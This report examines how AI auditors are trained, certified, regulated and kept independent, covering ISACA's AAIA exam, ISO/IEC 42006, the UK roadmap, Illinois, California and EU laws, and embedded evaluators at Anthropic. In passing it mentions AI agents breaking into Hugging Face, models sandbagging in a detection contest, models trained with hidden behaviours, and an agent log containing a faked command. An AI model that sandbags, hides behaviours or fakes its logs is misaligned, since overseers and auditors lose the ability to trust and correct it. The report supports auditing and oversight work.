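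### ISACA's exam for auditors

ISACA created its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in 2025 for people who already audit. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, anyone who holds its older title, Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), can apply. So can internal auditors and accountants with titles from other listed bodies, if their work centres on IT audit or advice. The list now includes bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Nigeria and Hong Kong, whereas ISACA's 2025 candidate guide named only three titles. An engineer with five years' experience testing the security of language models can't apply without first qualifying as an auditor or accountant.

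ISACA's AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, or 100 seconds a question. *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the weight to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations, and 21% to audit tools and techniques. Testing techniques are one of seven topics under operations. If the topics within each area carry equal weight, a candidate answers about six questions on how to test an AI system and about four on audit testing and sampling.

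Candidates may not bring a calculator, paper or notes to the exam, so it could test whether they know which confidence interval suits a small sample, but could hardly require them to calculate one. ISACA lists 23 tasks that the exam covers, none of which requires the candidate to run a model. Twenty-one begin with "Evaluate", and nine of those concern a management programme, such as the company's programme for privacy or for handling incidents.

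The pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800. ISACA adjusts the scale for differences between versions of the exam, so 450 doesn't correspond to a fixed share of correct answers. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and candidates may take the exam up to four times in twelve months, paying $459 or $599 each time. If the attempts were independent, someone with a 30% chance of passing each one would have a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

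According to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*, holders must report at least 10 hours of AI-related professional education a year and 30 over three years to keep the title. They must also pay a small annual fee and keep their earlier title active. ISACA checks a random selection of holders, but it asks for records such as certificates of completion and attendance rolls, which can show that an auditor attended a session on agents but not whether the auditor can now test one.

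The exam's outline dates from June 2025, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* that ISACA is updating its certifications and training faster because of AI. Faster updates will help keep the syllabus current, but the exam's format limits what it can test even when the questions are current.

A certification based on a multiple-choice exam is good enough for some employers. A bank with twenty IT auditors, for example, needs them to know what to ask about training data and model changes, and the exam is a cheap way to check this. But the bank would be wrong to have them test its loan assistant just because they hold the title.

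ISACA is also preparing a credential in AI governance. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ISACA was taking applications for a trial version and planned a full launch in early 2027. The credential will complete a series that already covers audit, security management and risk. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, called it an "umbrella" over those professions. Governance is mostly work for the people who run a company's controls, so the credential may do more to train auditors' clients than auditors themselves.

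Maundrill also reports that ISACA expects AI to take over most technical tasks in its members' field, leaving people with work that needs context, intuition and communication. If ISACA is right, an exam with little technical content would be sensible. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests caution, though, because the investigators needed technical skill to catch mistakes made by the model that read transcripts for them.

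### Lead auditors and ISO/IEC 42006

People who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, usually begin with a lead-auditor course of about five days. Trainees learn the standard's requirements, practise planning an audit and interviewing staff, and sit a written exam. Despite its name, the course alone does not qualify anyone to lead a certification audit.

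The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC, set out what else an auditor needs in ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) addresses this standard to the certifying firms, which must choose their auditors by its rules. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems;
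- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor;
- current knowledge, which the auditor maintains through further training and audits.

The earlier audits need not involve AI. An auditor can qualify by examining quality management at a furniture factory, provided they have also completed the year of AI-related work and the 24 hours of training. That experience is relevant because much of the work is the same. In both kinds of audit, the auditor traces a procedure through the records and asks staff whether they use it.

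Under the standard, every team member must understand AI concepts and the client's line of business. The team as a whole must cover data quality, bias, impact assessment, software development and machine-learning methods, but members can divide this knowledge among themselves because one person may not have all of it. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. This is the most practical of the required skills, and a certifier could easily test it with a made-up case.

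A lead auditor must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits. They must also have been supervised by someone who has carried out at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Very few people had done so when this requirement was published in July 2025, so three information-security audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027. A company certified during this period should ask which kind of experience its lead auditor had.

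A certifier must show that each auditor is competent through recognised qualifications and up-to-date training records. It must also use, "where applicable", the auditor's registration, completed courses, and audits that another competent auditor has watched. Watching someone work is by far the best evidence of the five, and it's a pity the standard leaves it partly optional. Bodies that accredit certifiers can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their checklist. The UK's accreditation service, UKAS, was still developing its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers after the government published its assurance roadmap in September 2025.

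The people who review the audit report must meet the same requirements as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can know less, as long as someone else did the review. Certifiers may not outsource the work, and before starting they must ask the client whether any material is too confidential to show them. If they can't audit the system properly without that material, they must refuse to do the audit until the client arranges access.

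An audit that follows these rules could still miss the mislabelled hires from the previous section. A team that meets the standard has to know about data quality and bias, so it should ask how the vendor defines a "good hire". But the rules don't require it to trace training records back to the personnel files, which is how an auditor would discover the mislabelling. The certificate must, however, state that it doesn't authorise the company to label any product.

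### Specialist courses, accountancy firms and research

Two smaller programmes train people specifically to audit algorithms. ForHumanity, a nonprofit whose volunteers write audit criteria, offers free online courses on those criteria and certifies people to audit against particular sets of them. This should make its auditors consistent, but they will also repeat any errors in the criteria. BABL AI, an American company that also audits algorithms, teaches machine learning, risk assessment, governance and the statistics of testing for bias and accuracy. Its programme ends with a capstone project in auditing. Both programmes are open to people with no accountancy or audit title, and BABL AI's comes closer than the AAIA to teaching the calculations in the lender example.

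Accountancy bodies put far more weight on supervised work. ICAEW has long required trainees to complete 450 days of it alongside their exams, and the US exam for certified public accountants includes simulations in which candidates work from a set of documents. Little of that experience concerns AI, so the large firms teach AI auditing themselves. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government found that assurance providers commonly train AI auditors in-house because few courses are of practical use and the relevant ones are expensive. In-house training may be excellent, but clients cannot compare one firm's with another's.

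Auditors who enter the field through research follow no set syllabus. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research tend to hire people for their record in machine learning, software or security, and often set applicants a practical task. People new to AI safety research can build that record through fellowships. MATS pairs fellows with experienced mentors for about three months, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. Fellows usually finish with a paper, some code or a set of tests that other researchers can rerun and criticise.

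Researchers don't have to learn independence rules, keep working papers or renew a credential. Some learn audit methods anyway, as METR's investigators did. But a talented research fellow could write a very good test of coding agents without checking whether the company's list of agents is complete.

### What each route examines by doing

The table compares the routes on three tasks. "By doing" means that someone else judges the candidate's performance of the task or its results.

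| Route | Who can enter | Rerunning an evaluation | Testing an agent | Inspecting records and interviewing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | Holders of an audit or accountancy title | Multiple choice at most | Multiple choice at most | Multiple choice, though many candidates did it for their earlier title |
| Auditor of ISO/IEC 42001 systems | People with four years in IT or data protection, and one with AI | Not required | Not required | By doing, in supervised audits |
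| ForHumanity | Anyone | Exam on the criteria at most | Exam on the criteria at most | Exam on the criteria |
| BABL AI | Anyone | Partly, through coursework on testing | Not a main subject | Partly, through the capstone project |
| Accountancy body and large firm | Trainees whom a firm hires | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm | By doing, over several years |
| Research fellowship or evaluation organisation | People who pass a competitive selection | By doing | By doing, for those who work on agents | Seldom |

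Training routes that assess technical skill through practical work give no formal credential, so an employer who searches by credential will miss people who trained this way. Conversely, a frontier developer that hires only well-known researchers may get excellent tests but a report that doesn't state its criteria.

Practical exams cost more to run and mark, which matters to a body like ISACA that serves 460,000 professionals, but other fields use them. OffSec, a security training company, gives penetration testers just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another day to write the report. Every candidate knows that there is a way in, so an AI audit exam built the same way would not test whether an auditor can recognise a system that has nothing wrong with it.

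### What the UK roadmap promised and delivered

The UK has tried to fix the shortage of auditors more deliberately than most countries. According to its roadmap, the assurance market had 524 companies in 2024, which employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy. The government hoped this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to using AI.

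In the roadmap, the government found that assurance firms had trouble hiring and that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certifications existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them. The Turing Institute's researchers found that the necessary skills were spread across the official standards for other occupations, none of which mentioned AI audit or the combination of skills it requires. They also found that auditors who examine a company's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Courses in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit each taught part of the job, but there was no clear path connecting them.

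The government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because standards for methods were immature and firms' services were too varied. It also thought that a regulated professional body would be premature. This seems right, since the value of a register depends on its entry test, and nobody had agreed on what that test should cover.

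The plan had four parts: a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of skills and competencies, guidance on what information auditors need from companies, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026 and would pay for new ways to assess highly capable AI.

By late 2026 the consortium had been set up, but most of its planned products did not yet exist. Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI and online safety, had announced it in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads the consortium, and its other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce the skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a list of the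 information auditors need. If the year runs from the announcement, these are due by about June 2027.

In late September 2026, the trade association techUK held a meeting to review progress. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work was under way on the framework, the code and the information list, but the sector still had "no agreed competency framework". The meeting was to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the fund was about half a year late. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to make assurance claims easier to compare. The centre does not provide training, but its work could help auditors a good deal.

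The Starmer government, which wrote the roadmap, left office during 2026, and the official website now labels the document as that government's publication. The consortium's code and register will be voluntary, so they could survive a loss of political interest better than the fund could.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* describes how investors already ask for assurance evidence before they buy into a company, insurers consider it when they set cover, and purchasing departments write AI governance into contracts. Buyers in a hurry will accept whatever certification is available. BCS called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it led the consortium, and it could gain from running one. That is a reason to agree on how auditors will be tested before creating a certification.

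*Going pro?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the US-based Center for Democracy and Technology, sets out options for turning assurance into a profession. Its proposals include modular certification, according to Hersey (2025) in *Professionalize AI assurance to drive uptake ahead of UK regulation, report urges*. Modules would suit mixed teams. A data scientist could qualify in error rates and data lineage and leave weight security to someone else, and a client could see which parts of the audit no one on the team had qualified for.

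### Does any credential predict better audits?

No published study appears to have shown that auditors with the AAIA, a lead-auditor certificate or any other AI credential find more faults, or raise fewer false alarms, than auditors without one. In its guide for AAIA candidates, ISACA claims that certification "proves to employers that you have what it takes". The independent studies mentioned in the guide rank ISACA's credentials by pay and impact, though pay reflects how capable employers believe credential holders are.

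A May 2026 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current approaches to AI assurance work, according to THINK Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Without a way to tell which audits are good, nobody can check whether certified auditors produce good ones. In financial auditing, some failures become visible through restatements, when a company admits that its audited accounts were wrong, but few AI audits are public enough for anyone to notice a similar failure.

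The credentials may still be useful despite this lack of evidence. Most are under three years old, and learning the material probably doesn't make auditors worse. But without better evidence, a client can't tell how much extra to pay for a certified auditor, and a regulator would be guessing if it made one credential compulsory.

A fairly simple way to test certification directly would be to give certified and uncertified auditors the same system with a planted fault and count how many in each group find it. If the true success rates were 50% and 70%, the study would need about 90 auditors in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Giving each auditor several faults to find would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to match the groups by experience, because people who seek certificates may have been better auditors to begin with. Testing people before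 and after a course, and comparing their change in performance with that of an untrained group, would deal with most of that problem.

### A proposed training sequence

The sequence below is a proposal, and no existing programme works this way. It combines the supervised audits of the certification route with the technical work of the research route. The durations are rough estimates.

1. **Foundation, four weeks.** Accountants learn how companies train and test models, while engineers learn about criteria, evidence, independence and the wording of conclusions. The exam supplies data and a computer, and asks for calculations as well as definitions.
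2. **Laboratory, eight weeks.** Trainees rerun a developer's evaluation, trace training records to their source, and reconstruct what an agent did from its logs. Each trainee's working papers then go to another trainee, who has to get the same result from the papers alone.
3. **Blind exercises, two weeks.** Trainees examine systems without knowing which have faults or how many do.
4. **Supervised audits, six months or more.** Trainees take part in at least three, including one at a company that only uses AI. They write down their own conclusion before they see the lead auditor's.
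5. **Renewal, every year.** Auditors examine a few new systems whose planted faults come from the past year's incidents.

The blind exercises matter most, and they need to include normal systems as well as faulty ones. In the sandbagging contest described earlier, the blue team accused every normal model it examined of sandbagging. On an exam with only faulty systems, such accusations would always be marked correct.

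Suppose a trainee examines ten systems, six with a serious fault and four without. To pass, the trainee must identify at least five of the six faulty systems and wrongly flag no more than one of the other four. Someone who tossed a coin for each system would pass 3% of the time. An auditor who finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of clean systems would pass 84% of the time, and one who finds 60% and wrongly flags 20% would pass 19%.

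If the weaker auditor can take the test four times, as ISACA allows, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once rises to 57%. It would be fairer to judge the first and second attempts together, across all twenty systems, so that one lucky attempt counts for less.

The ten systems shouldn't all be models. One could be a loan assistant whose monthly report leaves out the branches, and another an agent whose log contains a faked command. For hidden behaviours, examiners could train models using methods similar to AuditBench's, but would have to keep the models private and replace them often, since candidates talk to each other. Trainees should have AI tools, because working auditors do. In some exercises, the tool's summary should be wrong, to test which trainees check it.

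Examiners can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of, so an auditor could pass every year and still miss a new kind. No exam can remove this limitation, but drawing faults from recent incidents helps a little, and people from a rival organisation could design some of the test systems.

A trial need not be expensive by the field's standards. If blind exercises cost £5,000 per auditor, which is only a guess, running them for the 180 people in the study described above would cost £900,000, or about 8% of the UK's innovation fund.

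## Who authorises AI auditors, and can they be independent of the companies that pay them?

A certificate shows that an auditor once passed a test, but it doesn't stop an incompetent firm from selling audits or a competent one from being lenient with a client it hopes to keep. In most places, anyone can sell AI audits without a licence, and no public body reviews the work afterwards. Shea Brown, the founder of BABL AI, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients have no way to tell which firms can do the work. The article is from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI.

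Illinois and California both passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. Both laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that worries critics most.

### How other professions watch their auditors

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks an audit firm before and between its audits. It reads the firm's procedures, examines its auditors' files and watches some of the auditors at work. It can suspend a firm whose standards slip. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, told Fathom that accreditors are necessary because people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". But accreditors also charge the firms they accredit. Britain and the EU countries limit this problem by having one national accreditation body each, so a firm that dislikes a strict accreditor can't easily switch to a more lenient one. This is easier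 in the United States, where several accreditors compete.

A register is a public list of those allowed to audit AI systems. It costs little to run, and a regulator can remove people who break the rules, but the register is only as reliable as its entry test.

US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must also undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work every three years. The reviewers already know the subject, so the review is inexpensive and fairly expert. But they may be lenient because a peer will later review their own work. This would be a bigger problem among the few organisations able to test frontier models, whose staff often know each other.

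Government-backed inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms they inspect. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, chooses which audits to inspect and reads the working papers. It reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, down from 46% the year before. The PCAOB tends to select riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors were licensed accountants who knew that an inspector might read their files. Nobody inspects AI audits, so it is unknown how often their evidence falls short.

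Finally, people who relied on a bad audit may be able to sue. Fathom considers it almost entirely unresolved who is liable when an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Brown wants specialised insurance for auditors, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, wants the law to protect independent evaluators. Liability makes auditors more careful, but it can also push them towards narrow, vague conclusions that nobody could prove wrong. Its deterrent effect is also limited by how much an auditor can pay. A small nonprofit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to guard against one than against a much smaller disaster.

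The White House accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the assessors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still correct, and readers can check it against the two-page accord.

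### Illinois requires an audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The law, SB 315 or the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains the two tests for whether a company is one. The company must develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bank or employer that only uses such a model has no duty under the act. Because the first test measures computing rather than ability, a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing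 could also avoid the duty.

The Illinois act requires a developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains each deviation, assesses the internal controls and recommends improvements. The act mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident. As under the accord, the developer writes the rules that its auditor checks, but the Illinois act requires those rules to be public.

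The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Nobody has agreed on such standards for catastrophic risk, so the first few auditors will largely decide what the phrase means. According to the law firm Cooley, auditors must also be free of specified conflicts of interest. The official digest on LegiScan lists access among the audit provisions but does not specify a level, such as white-box access.

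Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firms' accounts differ slightly on what state officials get. Cooley says the developer gives the full report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, while Levi and colleagues' account could mean that they get only the redacted copy. The difference matters because an official with the full report could tell whether the developer had redacted trade secrets or unfavourable findings.

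Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, costs about $1 million or more, so a developer could find the first penalty cheaper than a good audit. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent than the penalty. A very shallow audit would cost even less than the penalty, and the act's competence requirement is the main defence against such audits.

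The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators' investigations and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. This is ordinary legal advice, but a developer that ran its safety investigations through its lawyers to keep them confidential could leave its auditor with much less to review.

Neither California nor New York law has an audit requirement like Illinois's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so Congress or a court could still stop the Illinois audits before they begin.

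### California authorises auditors, and Virginia studies the question

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that set rules for auditors but don't require any company to hire one.

SB 813 creates a selective group called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses. The company may pay the organisation market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

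That last rule stops a company from paying a bonus for a pass, but the auditor still has a financial reason to avoid losing the next contract. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report in the first year doesn't affect that year's fee, but it puts the remaining $4 million at risk.

A developer that hires a designated organisation gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the existence of an audit that met the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, fairly describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework, but no organisations have been designated yet.

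AB 1405 sets up a much broader register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checks whether they do might have to register, even if the work is unpaid.

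The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires little of applicants. A firm provides its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims of accuracy, but doesn't sit an exam. The state must announce prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The agency may add professional standards later, and could use that power to require something like the blind exercises proposed in the previous section.

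The rules for registered auditors are stricter:

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- They can't assess controls that they designed, built or ran.
- A firm can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
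- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
- The report must list what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, and can't punish employees who report misconduct.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version dropped this rule, so an auditor can apply for a job at a company days after signing a favourable report on it. People in this field do move quickly between evaluating AI companies and working for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that urges California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. Neither move was improper, but both show why the deleted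 rule would have mattered.

Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence requirements by following their own profession's independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. They are therefore subject to an established system of peer review and discipline that other AI auditors lack, though it wasn't designed to judge whether someone can test a model. Under the law, the audited company receives the audit report, and no one is required to publish it.

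Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about fragmentation is reasonable, although SB 813 directs the agency to align with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable.

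Virginia has gone the least far. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

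### Europe mostly trusts the maker

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider can do this itself, without outside review. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and keeps the records for regulators.

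Some AI systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Providers of remote biometric identification must use one unless they have fully applied official European standards or common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body too. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, which are outside this scheme.

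A notified body must be independent of the provider and may not have helped to design the system, but the provider usually chooses and pays it. A similar arrangement failed in Europe when TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before announced visits. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

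The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
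| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None required; the state will designate qualified organisations | The developer, if it wants one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; register due by 1 January 2029 | None required; auditors of certain controls must register | Usually the audited company |
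| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; orders a study | None yet | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force; these duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Self-assessment for most listed uses, a notified body for some systems | Usually the provider |

The auditors that the accord's signatories hire by the end of 2026 could work for two years before California's register opens.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

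The best evidence on whether payment corrupts audits comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for two years and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

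1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of from the plant.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. The auditors knew that this might happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system, and engineers measured pollution there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. The reported readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

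Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditor's work under both systems, which suggests that the old incentives did more harm than any shortage of honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

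The experiment is strong evidence, but it can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new rules were subject to all the changes at once. Central payment without the repeat measurements might have had a much smaller effect.

AI auditors surely face the same basic incentive. It may be stronger among frontier developers, because an auditor who upsets one of six big clients has few others. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring a physical quantity against a clear legal limit, so an engineer with the same instrument could show that a reading was false. If an AI auditor calls a developer's monitoring "adequate", another expert might dispute that judgement without proving any dishonesty. The extreme rate of false reports in Gujarat is therefore a poor forecast for AI, where leniency might take a subtler form, such as a narrower scope or milder wording.

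The design carries over best to large groups of similar audits, such as those of hiring tools, lenders' models and customer-service agents. These areas have many clients, a fair number of competent audit firms, and results that a second team can recompute from the same data. Random assignment is harder for frontier developers, because only a handful of organisations could audit them and each new auditor has to learn the developer's secrets.

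The repeat checks also need adjusting for auditors with few clients. If a regulator rechecks one audit in five, someone who writes ten false reports a year has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor with a single frontier client writes one report a year, and could falsify it five years running with a 33% chance of escaping any check. It would be better for the regulator to visit every frontier audit and repeat a random fifth of its tests.

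### When employers decide whether the law applies

Gujarat's plants submitted to audits, but a company can avoid an audit altogether under New York City's law on hiring tools, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law requires an employer that uses such a tool to publish a summary of its yearly bias audit and tell applicants that the tool is in use. But it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and in practice each employer judges whether its own tool does.

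In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some surely used no such tool and others may have decided that a recruiter's involvement took theirs out of scope. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful.

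An employer may also have good reason not to publish its audit results. If the audit shows that women pass at 65% of the men's rate, the published summary could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's penalty for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two complaints in about two years. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, a gap that, as in Gujarat, became visible only when somebody independent repeated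 the work.

The problem of scope also applies to lenders, landlords and employers elsewhere, because nobody has a list of which ones use AI for which decisions, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. Scope should be much less of a problem for frontier developers. Illinois defines them by computing and revenue, there are few of them, and a journalist could notice within a day that a famous company had failed to publish its audit. Enforcement might still be weak, because an official who only checks that a report exists would accept a bad one.

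### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026). The team would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both how the company trains models and the finished products. Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth in their models' abilities, and embedded evaluators would let rivals and governments confirm that they had. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

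In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a possible law.

Embedding evaluators in a company addresses some of the weaknesses of METR's visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who is there every week can see decisions as staff make them and doesn't depend on transcripts the company picked. By October, Anthropic had let in six METR employees and given them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators.

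Critics object first that auditors would be too close to the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also wants auditors to have more access to people, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a distance, because engineers are more likely to mention a muted alarm informally to an auditor they know.

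Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. Their record partly supports the critics. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the Columbia professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Unlike METR, though, supervisors have a legal right of access, so a bank can't throw them out.

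Gyges (2026) makes this point most forcefully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' rules. The essay's answer to its title question, a flat "No", goes too far, since evaluators with no legal power can still find a fault and publish it. But revocable access is a serious weakness, because it gives evaluators who want to stay some reason to save harsh criticism for the largest problems.

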